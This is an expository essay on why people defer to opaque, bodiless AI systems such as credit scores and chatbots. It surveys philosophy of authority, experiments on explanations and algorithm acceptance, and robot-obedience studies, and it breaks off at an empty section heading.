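# How people respond to AI authorities that have no body and do not show their reasoning

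## What makes an AI system an opaque authority

An opaque AI authority is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose answers or decisions people take as a reason to believe or do something, even though they cannot follow how the system reached them. Credit scores, fraud alerts, automated exam marks and chatbots can all be opaque authorities. Most such systems have no body, and people encounter them as text, a voice, a number or a letter announcing a decision. In 2009 the internet writer Clay Shirky wrote about "algorithmic authority" with Google and Wikipedia in mind, and sociologists and lawyers were studying unexplained scores well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

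Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. A clerk types in her details, a program returns a score of 540, and the bank lends only to people who score 600 or more, so the clerk turns her down. Neither she nor the clerk can see which details counted against her. That evening she describes a quarrel with her partner to a chatbot. It replies with three paragraphs, the last of which concludes that he is manipulating her, and she believes this.

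Both systems are opaque because the people they affect cannot see how they turn inputs into outputs. The score has *practical authority* because the bank's staff take it as a reason to act. The chatbot's verdict has *epistemic authority* because she takes it as a reason to believe something, instead of weighing the evidence herself. Her expectation that the chatbot is competent and means well is *trust*. Acting on the verdict, such as by moving out, is *reliance*, and letting it replace her own judgement is *deference*. If she accepts that the bank has the right to decide by score, even while she resents the refusal, she grants the decision *legitimacy*.

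### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers to fit a mass of examples. The first is secrecy. A company or state agency may hide its method to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people gaming it. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code. The third is scale. A learned procedure can be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that even specialists with full access to it cannot explain in human terms why a given input led to a given output. A disclosure order can end secrecy, and an expert auditor can make up for a layperson's lack of knowledge, but neither does much about the opacity that comes from scale.

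This matters for "open" models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that fix how the model turns input into output. How much publication reveals depends on the model. Suppose the bank uses a simple scorecard:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each w is the number of points that fact earns. Once the bank publishes the w's, an applicant can work out how many points she lost for a late payment. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, also consists of weights, but there may be billions of them, and the input passes through many layers that each transform the result of the one before. The effect of any one weight depends on the rest of the input and on the other weights, so no single weight is the number of points for a late payment. Someone who downloads the weights can repeat the whole calculation and get the same output without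 learning the reason for it. Publishing the weights therefore ends secrecy about the model itself but does not reduce the opacity that comes from its scale. The training data may also remain secret, as may the instructions a company adds when it puts the model into a product.

Philosophers of science call a related idea Humphreys opacity, after Paul Humphreys, who worked on computer simulation. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes it as the inability of the responsible decision-maker to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known and useful output. Opacity in this sense depends on who is deciding and how much time they have. A bank's score is opaque to a clerk who cannot trace the steps behind it while the applicant waits, but not to a modelling team that might trace them in a week.

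People have used methods despite this kind of opacity. Schliesser recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) that physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, even where nobody could follow them in practice. The anthropologist Jennifer Cearns goes further and argues that opacity itself gives AI outputs authority, a psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

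Many current chatbots display a "chain of thought", intermediate text that looks like reasoning, before or beside the answer, but they can still be opaque. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite studies in which the displayed steps did not faithfully represent the process behind the output. They add that users often see only a summary written by a smaller model.

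### Authority over belief and authority over action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the example of a doctor to distinguish theoretical (or epistemic) authority from practical authority. The doctor is a theoretical authority because her diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe they have the illness. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act.

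According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, pre-emption sets either apart from ordinary advice. An authoritative directive is a reason to act and also a reason to set aside certain competing reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, a workplace manager's instruction displaces the employee's thought that some other task would be more efficient, but not the thought that the assigned task is dangerous, because safety lies outside the manager's authority. Similarly, the bank's cut-off displaces the clerk's impression that this applicant looks sound, but presumably not her knowledge that somebody typed the income wrongly.

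Linda Zagzebski applied pre-emption to belief. On her account, when I have good grounds to trust another person's way of reaching a belief more than my own, the fact that that person holds the belief replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, accepts that epistemic authority exists but thinks this version is too loose. Someone who copies a neighbour's gardening is not under the neighbour's authority, because the neighbour has not told her to do anything. Authority in Raz's sense is a power that people exercise through acts such as ordering or telling, and holding a belief is not such an act. McMyler also doubts that reasons for belief can pre-empt one another in the way Raz says reasons for action can.

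Neither philosopher was writing about machines, but the objection applies to them too. A chatbot's output is worded as if someone were telling you something, but it is unclear whether anyone is. If nobody is, the woman who accepts its verdict on her partner is more like the person copying the neighbour than a patient who takes a doctor's word. The score raises less difficulty, because the bank that made the rule is an agent that can issue directives. The study of how people respond does not have to settle this question. Political philosophers distinguish justified authority from *de facto* authority, which exists when enough people treat a source as having the right to be obeyed. Experiments and usage figures can show only de facto authority.

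An output can have either kind of authority or both, and people in the same office may disagree about which it has. *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns, 2026) describes a local government in the UK that used private software to combine data about parents from several public agencies and generate a risk profile for each child. People continued to disagree about whether the profiles should inform social workers' decisions, by giving them reasons to believe something about a family, or replace those decisions and so determine what happened to the family.

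### What the authority rests on

The German sociologist Max Weber asked why people obey, and most writing on the subject is still organised around his answer. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) named three grounds on which people accept domination as legitimate. Tradition is the authority of the "eternal yesterday", of customs people follow because they have always followed them. Charisma is personal devotion to someone with an extraordinary gift, such as a prophet or a war leader. Legality is belief in the validity of statutes and in the competence of officials who act under rationally made rules. He added that pure types are rare, and that much obedience comes from fear, hope and self-interest.

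Credit scores and the scoring systems of public agencies seem to draw their authority mainly from legality, since they apply one procedure to everyone and are backed by an institution with rules. However, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that such systems extend Weber's legal authority without the institutional accountability he assumed, drawing instead on apparent neutrality and demonstrated efficiency. They also lack predictable rules. According to *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), Weber's modern state rests on rules that are both impersonal and predictable. A neural network is impersonal, but a citizen cannot look up in advance how it will assess her case.

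A general chatbot fits Weber's scheme less well. No statute gives it an office. Some users credit it with superhuman intelligence, which is close to charisma, but there is no leader for them to follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* remarks that language models create a social relation between their users and the people who wrote the training texts. From this, one could argue that a chatbot has some traditional authority because its answers carry some of the weight of accumulated writing. Nobody appears to have tested whether users see it that way.

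Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, propose adding a fourth type, "rational-technical authority", which derives its legitimacy from statistical optimisation and claims of objectivity. The label describes how companies and agencies present their systems. The paper offers less support for it as an explanation of why people comply, since it compares the Galileo affair with content moderation by large platforms and does not measure users' motives.

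The P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* quotes at length from Shirky's 2009 post, which describes how a process gains authority from its users in stages. The process takes in unvetted material from many sources and publishes a result without a human manager's approval. The results turn out to be good, and people come to trust it. They then notice that others in their group trust it too, and from that point the group accepts checking Wikipedia, for example, as answering the question. No person vouches for the result by saying "Trust this because you trust me." Shirky put such authority on a spectrum from settling a bet in a bar to serving as evidence in a dissertation.

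Shared acceptance gives a system its authority, even if the system is poor. The Madisonian law blog post *Assessing Algorithmic Authority* takes up the example of credit rating agencies such as Moody's, which everyone accepted but which performed poorly.

Chatbots fit this description closely, because they draw on unvetted sources, no human signs off on their answers, and users know that their friends ask them too. Credit scores fit it badly, because a bank vouches for the result and the applicant never decided to regard the score as authoritative. *Algorithmic Authority* (Lustig, 2022) widened the term to include the power of algorithms to direct people as well as inform them. Lustig interviewed and surveyed users of the digital currency Bitcoin in about 2014. They preferred the authority of an algorithm to that of banks and governments, which they considered untrustworthy, but they acknowledged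 that human judgement had to mediate it. Lustig judged that algorithms draw mainly on Weber's legal type of authority, with some charismatic authority in the religious language used about Bitcoin's unknown creator.

Her case also shows that an algorithm can have authority, at least among enthusiasts, with hardly any opacity. Bitcoin's code is public, and her participants knew it well and discussed it constantly.

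### Trust, reliance, deference and legitimacy

Trust, reliance, deference and belief in legitimacy can occur separately, though everyday speech blurs them. Suppose the bank clerk has for years watched the bank refuse reliable customers because of the score, and thinks the score is badly made. She does not trust it, but she relies on it every day because her job depends on applying it. She does not defer to it in her own mind, where she still thinks the woman across the desk would repay. In Raz's terms, the score pre-empts her reasons for acting but not her reasons for believing. She may still think that a bank is entitled to set its own lending rules, and so regard a decision as legitimate even though she believes it is wrong.

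An applicant could be convinced that a bank's score of her is accurate and still be convinced that no bank should judge people this way. The system's good performance does not answer her objection. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns against confusing performance with authorisation. It cites the legal psychologist Tom Tyler's work showing that people comply because they regard authorities and procedures as proper, not only because the outcomes benefit them. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), opacity makes that acceptance harder to win.

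Scholars disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine at all. Torkestani and Mansouri cite the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), who argues that people can only rely on AI, because trust requires a moral agent who can make commitments. Ryan may be right about what trust would have to be to make sense, but people still expect good intentions of a chatbot, and that expectation affects what they do even if it is mistaken. Lustig uses a less demanding definition of trust that easily covers machines. It comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defines trust as the probability that a person, before being able to check, assigns to another's performing some action.

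The definition a study uses affects how its results should be interpreted. Torkestani and Mansouri cite a review of 2,000 papers that found more than a dozen incompatible definitions of "trustworthiness". Surveys in which people report little trust in AI do not necessarily contradict logs that show heavy use, because the surveys measure attitudes and the logs record behaviour.

### Borderline cases

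A calculator is not an opaque authority, because its method is public and anyone with enough time can check the answer on paper. It does, however, meet one of Burrell's conditions, lack of technical knowledge, since few of its users could explain how the chip finds a square root. Lack and colleagues class calculators with clocks and maps, as artefacts that help people think but have no expertise, judgement or responsibility. They also write that many people grant a calculator epistemic authority, which seems right, since hardly anyone redoes the sum.

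A satnav is a more borderline case, but it is an opaque practical authority over a narrow range of choices. Drivers follow its instructions, usually without seeing the traffic data or the routing formula, though they can overrule it at the next junction. Lack and colleagues discuss a washing machine that keeps predicting the wrong finishing time, and whose owner learns from experience how much to trust it. Drivers learn how much to trust a satnav in the same way, but less well, because they never find out how long the other road would have taken.

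The refused loan applicant cannot do that, and she doesn't learn from the outcome either, because the bank never lends her the money and nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it. A credit score is therefore a clear case of an opaque authority, even when the formula is a simple scorecard that is opaque only because it is kept secret. The chatbot is also a clear case, because its scale makes it opaque and it answers questions of every sort, including ones about a marriage, where no finishing time will ever show that its answer was wrong.

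Human experts can be opaque too. A nurse with thirty years' experience who says that a patient "looks wrong" but cannot say why meets Schliesser's definition, because no one, including the nurse, can survey the steps behind her judgement. But she is in the room, could lose her licence, and can take a second look when a colleague objects. Someone affected by a score or a chatbot usually deals with no such person, or only with a clerk who knows no more than they do.

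People respond to systems like these in several ways. They may treat a system as neutral infrastructure and not notice that it makes choices. Some follow its answers and instructions without checking them. Others consult it as an oracle, asking it to settle personal or moral questions that have no checkable answer. A few hold it sacred, as something set apart from ordinary questioning and linked to a higher power. Many doubt it, and some refuse its decisions. The same person can respond differently to different systems. The woman at the bank may have found the bank through a search ranking she never thought about, then disputed her credit score, and later asked a chatbot about her partner.

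## Whether hidden reasoning raises or lowers belief

Researchers who work on "explainable AI", meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs, have mostly assumed that people believe a system less when they cannot see how it works. Laws that require companies to explain their algorithms fit this assumption. Cearns expects the reverse, arguing that opacity itself gives AI outputs authority. Some evidence supports each view, and part of the disagreement comes from confusing seeing how a system works with reading a justification of its answer.

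### The argument from oracles

Webb Keane, an anthropologist interested in religion, and Ambuj Tewari, an AI researcher, argue in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) that people see authority in AI partly because it is opaque. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. When a question goes beyond ordinary human judgement, people look for a source that they believe knows more than any human could.
2. If nobody can trace how a source reaches its answers, it seems to have no stake in them and to be in touch with something beyond human limits.
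3. AI is such a source, because neither its users nor its designers can trace how it arrives at an answer.
4. Its opacity therefore adds to its authority.

The idea that an answer seems disinterested when nobody can trace how it was produced comes from anthropologists' work on divination, which often uses chance. In the Ram Shalaka oracle, someone with a question puts a finger on a random square of a 15-by-15 grid. A fixed counting procedure leads from that square to a verse of the Ramcharitmanas, a sixteenth-century Hindu scripture, and the verse is the answer. Nobody can explain how the choice of square connects with the question. Because chance picked the verse, the answer does not seem to serve anyone's interests, and people who want guidance from a higher source do not mind that they cannot follow the process.

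Keane and Tewari cite a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 49% of the messages sought information or advice. This is good evidence that people want advice, but it only weakly supports the idea that they want a superhuman adviser. Someone can ask a chatbot for advice because it is cheap, quick and available at any hour, without believing that it knows more than any human.

The step from "untraceable" to "disinterested" is weaker. Pointing at a random square hides the reason for an answer and also takes the answer out of anyone's control, whereas a company that keeps its formula secret still controls the answer. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) recalls the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in 2013 to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent and was sentenced to six years, based in part on an algorithm that rated him at high risk of reoffending.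 He contested the rating on appeal because the algorithm was proprietary and he could not learn how it had produced the rating.

People who think an AI is impartial may do so because it is a machine, rather than because its reasoning is hidden. Lack and colleagues describe the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume machines are precise and objective. People apply this shortcut to pocket calculators even though the method calculators use is public. Someone who considers a chatbot neutral for the same reason would still do so if they could see how it worked.

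The claim that AI is untraceable is largely right for chatbots, which are so large that even specialists cannot trace how they produce an answer. Schliesser adds that the model cannot inspect its own workings either. But people wrote the texts that the model learned from, and a company with products to sell trained it, so its answers are not the product of chance in the way that a Ram Shalaka verse is. Users who find it disinterested may be mistaken.

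To test whether hiding a system's reasoning changes how much people believe it, researchers need to give people similar advice from a system whose workings they can see and from one whose workings they cannot. Many well-known experiments make a different comparison. In 2019, for example, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. That comparison does not show whether people would have followed the algorithm's advice more or less closely if they could see how it worked.

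### Two algorithms at a fashion company

A field experiment by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, comes closest to making the comparison the argument needs. It took place at a large fashion company, which Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies as Tapestry, the owner of Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store, trying to avoid both running out and being left with unsold stock.

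For half of these decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales:

forecast = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃

Here s₁ is last week's sales, s₂ and s₃ are sales from the two weeks before that, and the a's are weights that add up to 1. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and sales of 40, 30 and 20 bags, the forecast is 20 + 9 + 4 = 33. An allocator can see at once that last week's sales account for most of the forecast. If she remembers that the store was running a promotion that week, she may decide 33 is too high.

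For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model. It used sixteen weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays, and relied on patterns in the data instead of an explicit rule. An allocator who disagreed with a recommendation had no obvious step to dispute. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

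When the allocators felt very uncertain about the right number, they accepted more recommendations from the model they could not interpret, and they performed better with it. The two algorithms performed about equally well, so the researchers attributed the difference to how the allocators used the advice. Those who overruled the simple algorithm ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and brought in less revenue.

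To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision-makers, two managers and two developers). They offer two explanations, "overconfident troubleshooting" and "social proofing". In the first, allocators who could see the simple algorithm's inputs thought they understood its process better than they did, so they made up stories about how the inputs led to the recommendation, found fault with those stories and rejected the advice. In the second, allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model and, because they were uncertain, took this as a sign that it was sound.

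This is strong evidence that hidden reasoning can raise acceptance, since it comes from people doing their ordinary work with money at stake. It gives little support to the idea that opacity makes a system seem more than human. According to the researchers, the allocators accepted the opaque model because they could not find flaws in it and because people like themselves had vouched for it. The second reason is close to Shirky's account, in which a source gains authority when members of a group see that the others accept it.

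It is also hard to isolate the effect of opacity. The opaque model drew on more data, so an allocator might reasonably have trusted it more, and the researchers attribute its higher acceptance to the combination of colleagues' involvement and the difficulty of interrogating the model. An experiment without the colleagues' involvement might have found a smaller difference or none. Both algorithms also forecast sales, rather than writing prose or answering questions as a chatbot does.

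### Why human deciders seem easier to understand

Judges, recruiters and doctors seldom explain how they reach their decisions, yet people complain less about their opacity than about that of algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. Psychologists call the general tendency the illusion of explanatory depth: people overestimate how well they understand machines, natural phenomena and public policies until somebody asks them to explain one.

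The researchers used that request in three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited through the online labour marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants considered either a human or an algorithm doing the same job. The jobs were judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, assessing job applicants from video interviews and diagnosing disease from MRI scans. Some participants only rated how well they understood the process, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). Others had to write out in detail how the process worked before giving their rating.

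| Task | Decider | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Video interviews | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| MRI scans | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| MRI scans | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Someone who rates her understanding of judges at 5 is presumably rating a feeling of familiarity. When she has to write down what a judge looks at, how much each thing counts and how the judge combines them, she finds she can't. Being asked to explain gives her no new information about judges, so if her rating then falls, the first rating was too high. Ratings of the algorithm also fell, but they started lower and fell less. For the risk of reoffending, the gap between the judge's ratings and the algorithm's shrank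 from 1.39 points to 0.19. For recruiters, a gap of 0.80 remained, so the illusion of understanding may not account for the whole difference.

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion to projection, in which people consult their own sense of how they would decide and assume that another human does the same. To test this, they varied participants' confidence in their own judgement. Some read that ordinary people find the risk of reoffending easy to assess and are good at it, while others read that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. All participants rated their understanding before and after trying to explain. In the confident group, the rating fell by 1.38 points for a judge and 0.72 for an algorithm. In the less confident group, it fell by 0.48 for a judge and 0.91 for an algorithm, but the difference between these two falls was not statistically significant.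 Greater self-confidence had inflated people's sense of understanding the judge but left their sense of understanding the algorithm much the same.

Another experiment weakened the projection directly. When participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, their ratings of the radiologist fell by 0.36 points instead of 1.06. The same exercise had no significant effect for an algorithm.

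Most of these experiments measured a feeling of understanding rather than belief. Only one additional experiment, about recruiting, linked the illusion to trust, and there it led people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. This is less evidence than the paper has for its other findings, but it suggests how opacity could count against AI even when human and machine are equally opaque. People may notice the opacity of a neural network but overlook that of an experienced nurse because the network does not feel like a mind they already know.

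The finding is compatible with much of what Keane and Tewari argue. Their examples are questions that ordinary human judgement seems unable to settle, whereas Bonezzi and colleagues studied jobs that competent people do every day. A patient can compare an algorithm with a radiologist, but someone who consults an oracle may have no familiar human alternative in mind. Bonezzi and colleagues also allow that projection could sometimes lead people to prefer machines. For example, a manager who knows that he warms to good-looking candidates may expect other recruiters to do the same, and so prefer the algorithm.

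Chatbots resemble people more than risk scores do, because they write in the first person and many display what looks like a train of thought. If people project more onto whatever seems similar to them, they should feel that they understand chatbots better than other algorithms, even if they know no more about how chatbots actually work. The 2022 experiments did not test this.

### What happens when a system gives reasons

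To counter misplaced authority, Keane and a co-author called in an earlier *Spectator Australia* article for a rule that AI apps show some of the evidence behind their answers and make clear that they give only probabilities. Users would then see that the machine draws on human intelligence. If AI gets its authority from opacity, showing reasons should reduce that authority.

Hiding the reasoning behind an answer often seems to lower belief in it. Lack and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues (2025) for the claim that something that merely looks like an explanation can increase trust in an AI's answer, even when its content is random and unrelated to the answer. Ding and colleagues studied citations in chatbot answers, which are a limited sort of explanation because they point to a source without telling the reader how the model produced its text. Still, if a random citation raises trust,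 the reader cannot be responding to what the cited page contains.

Lack and colleagues also describe a study in which clinicians saw AI outputs alongside several kinds of explanation. Many did not notice when two explanations conflicted by prioritizing opposite features. Some saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". That remark comes as close as any of this evidence to the attitude Keane and Tewari describe, in which people credit a source with higher knowledge because they cannot make sense of it. But these clinicians were responding to an explanation they could not make sense of, which impressed them without making the model's workings any clearer.

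*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment that compared AI advice with and without reasons. Lane and her colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, whom the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes as non-experts, evaluated 48 proposals. Some evaluations used no AI. In others, the language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the proposal without giving a rationale, and in the rest it also gave a written rationale.

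iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports the team's later finding that recommendations given without rationales improved evaluators' decisions. Written rationales made evaluators more compliant without improving their decisions, and evaluators who read them were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong. *LLM narrative explanations do not improve decision accuracy but increase reliance* (2026) reports the same pattern from a large experiment in which people assigned cases to categories. Explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions, including the incorrect ones, without making their answers more accurate.

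These results seem to conflict with the one from Tapestry, where people accepted the more transparent system less. A likely explanation is that the two studies showed people different kinds of reasoning. The allocators at Tapestry saw a formula such as a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃, which favours no particular conclusion, and an allocator who knows the stores can check it for something it leaves out. The evaluators read a rationale from GPT-4 that starts from the recommendation and gives reasons for it. An evaluator who wants to disagree has to find the counter-arguments herself while reading a fluent case for the other side. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so this explanation is not certain.

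Seeing how a model works does not always make people more critical of it. We Count, an AI inclusion project at the Inclusive Design Research Centre, summarises a series of experiments in which greater transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's sizeable mistakes. The experimenters thought the extra information had overloaded participants. An average of three weeks' sales is easy to take in, but a display of many factors and weights may use up the attention people need to question whether the answer is plausible.

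A chatbot's displayed chain of thought appears to show how the system reached its answer, but it may work more like an argument for that answer. The displayed steps are an unreliable record of the process, and some products reduce them to brief labels such as "planning" or "evaluating". Lack and colleagues argue that such displays encourage deference in two stages. First, phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" lead users to see the system as something that thinks, and so as something that could make a judgement for them. That alone is not enough, since people don't trust every thinking person's judgement on, for example, a medical dose. Users defer only if they also believe that the system is more competent or better informed than they are.

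Their paper is conceptual, and they say plainly that displayed reasoning need not increase deference. The closest evidence comes from experiments with written rationales, which suggest that people rely more on answers that come with one. But unlike a rationale, which supports a settled conclusion, a chain of thought can include false starts and reversals. Some users might find these reassuring as signs of care, while others might trust the answer less after seeing the model nearly give a different one.

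Technology that guaranteed the displayed steps were exactly the ones that produced the answer would solve only part of the problem. Lack and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and that a user who reads it may not reject the answer. In the clinical research they cite, almost every kind of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, but did not necessarily make them better at telling good advice from bad.

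### When opacity helps and when it hurts

How people respond to unexplained advice depends partly on what they already know. Lack and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from AI that explained itself in various formats. With explanations written by a language model, lay participants showed more automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when it is wrong. Experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which seems to be about the same study, reports that adding explanations can do more harm than good. Lay people have little knowledge with which to check a fluent explanation, and might do better with an unexplained diagnosis and a warning about how often the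 system is wrong.

Experience can also make decisions worse. The allocators at Tapestry were experienced too, and their experience led them to reject good advice once they could see how the algorithm had produced it. The physicians who kept to their own judgment were rejecting bad advice. An expert's willingness to challenge the system improves decisions only when the expert is right more often than the system in the cases where they disagree.

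Hidden reasoning matters much less when people can check the result. Schliesser discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's description of an AI that arrives at a proof as if by helicopter, with no record of the journey. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line and accept it without knowing how the AI found it. Tao regrets losing what people learn on the way, such as which tools work and how one part of mathematics connects with another. A chatbot's verdict on someone's marriage can't be checked line by line, so whoever believes it is relying on the standing of the source. The argument from oracles is most plausible in such cases, but it remains untested there, because none of these experiments asked an AI a question like whether it is all right to lie to protect someone's feelings.

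People also accept processes they cannot follow when somebody they trust has checked them. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good clinical studies have shown that they are effective. Lack and colleagues, who take the comparison from the philosopher Alex John London, think AI tools in medicine should earn acceptance in the same way. Schliesser similarly observes that rulers depend on bureaucracies that are opaque to them, and that states have responded by building up specialists and institutions to monitor and audit the work. The colleagues who tested the model at Tapestry did this kind of checking on a small scale. Opacity is likely to do more damage where nobody has checked the system, or where only its sellers have.

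Some people prefer not to see an AI's reasons. *Preference for Explanations* (Chan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that they were happy to use the predictions but avoided the explanations when their financial incentives conflicted with fairness. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, adds that they skipped the explanations most when their bonuses depended on repayment. An officer who does not know why an applicant scored badly can refuse her without considering whether the reason was fair, though the applicant has good reason to ask for an explanation, as Loomis did.

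## What the lack of a body changes

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice cannot see anyone giving the answer or how the chatbot reached it. There are two opposing views on how the lack of a body affects a system's authority.

On the *social-presence* view, people react to a body in the room much as they react to another person. A robot that stands beside you, turns its head towards you and waits is hard to ignore, so a system without a body should have less influence. On the *unseen-source* view, a system without a body should have more influence. A body makes a speaker ordinary because it puts the speaker in one place, where people can face it and argue with it. A source with no body or location may seem impartial, present everywhere and hard to confront.

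### Robots in the room and robots on a screen

More experiments support the social-presence view. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experimental works comparing physical robots with robots on video and with virtual agents, which are animated characters on a screen. Robots were more persuasive, and people thought better of them, when they were in the same room than when they were on a screen. But when a physical robot and an animated character both appeared on a screen, people responded to them in the same way. Li concluded that sharing a space with the robot matters, and that a physical body somewhere else makes no difference.

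*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on live video. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to follow an odd request, such as throwing a book in the bin, when the robot was in the room.

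Li's review tallied results by their direction, so it gives no average size for the effect. All the agents it compared also had a visible body of some kind, if only a picture. The review therefore doesn't show how much influence a system loses when it has no picture either, as with a text-only chatbot.

### Following a robot through smoke

In the best-known study of misplaced trust in a robot, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a robot to a conference room and filled in a survey. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a fire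 alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot, now lit up in red, pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building that they had never used. The way they had come in was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it perform badly. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) mentions four more people, two who never left the room and two the researchers removed from the study. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they came in.

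No comparison group heard the same instruction from a loudspeaker or saw it on a lit sign, so the effect of the robot's body is unknown. The robot's label may largely explain why people followed it. The researchers wondered whether the robot had become an "authority figure" in the rush of an emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered: participants may have guessed that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. People may trust a robot less when it is only simulated, but the lack of smoke and an alarm could also explain the difference.

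### Obeying a robot that won't let you stop

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell people to give someone else what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When they hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with fixed prompts. Researchers have since put a robot in the experimenter's place.

In a 2013 study by Cormier and colleagues, people renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When they asked to stop, the experimenter said "Please continue. We need more data", and used three firmer prompts if they insisted, according to the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Half of the participants had an actor in a lab coat as the experimenter, and the other half had Nao, a robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 46% of those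 with the robot continued for the full 80 minutes after saying they wanted to quit, compared with 86% of those with the actor.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared different robot bodies on the same task. With Nao, 46% of participants continued to the end, compared with 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a box resembling a computer server. The researchers found no effect of the robot's form and suggested that its perceived status as an authority matters more. This fits poorly with the social-presence view, since people obeyed a talking box about as often even though it has little social body.

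Some experiments find no difference in how often people obey machines and humans. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, repeated Milgram's shock experiment with a maximum of ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 90% of participants pressed all ten, whether a robot or a professor gave the orders. With only 20 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ by 15 or 20 percentage points. A later study at SWPS University, where the three researchers work, found a small gap, with 63% obeying a robot and 75% obeying a human.

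People can also obey a machine that has no physical body in the room. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) gave 60 women 18 increasingly uncomfortable tasks, including singing, imitating a monkey and throwing a coffee cup on the floor. Half took their instructions from an animated woman and half from a real one, both over video chat. The two groups obeyed equally and reported similar stress and shame.

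A body in the room therefore seems to help get people to comply with strange requests, but much of their obedience comes from the role, such as "experimenter", "instructor" or "emergency guide". Software can hold a role like that without a body, as AI supervisors do when they assign work by text message. Acting too authoritative may even backfire. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* reports that robots persuaded people better when they did not act as if they were in charge.

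### The voice with no visible source

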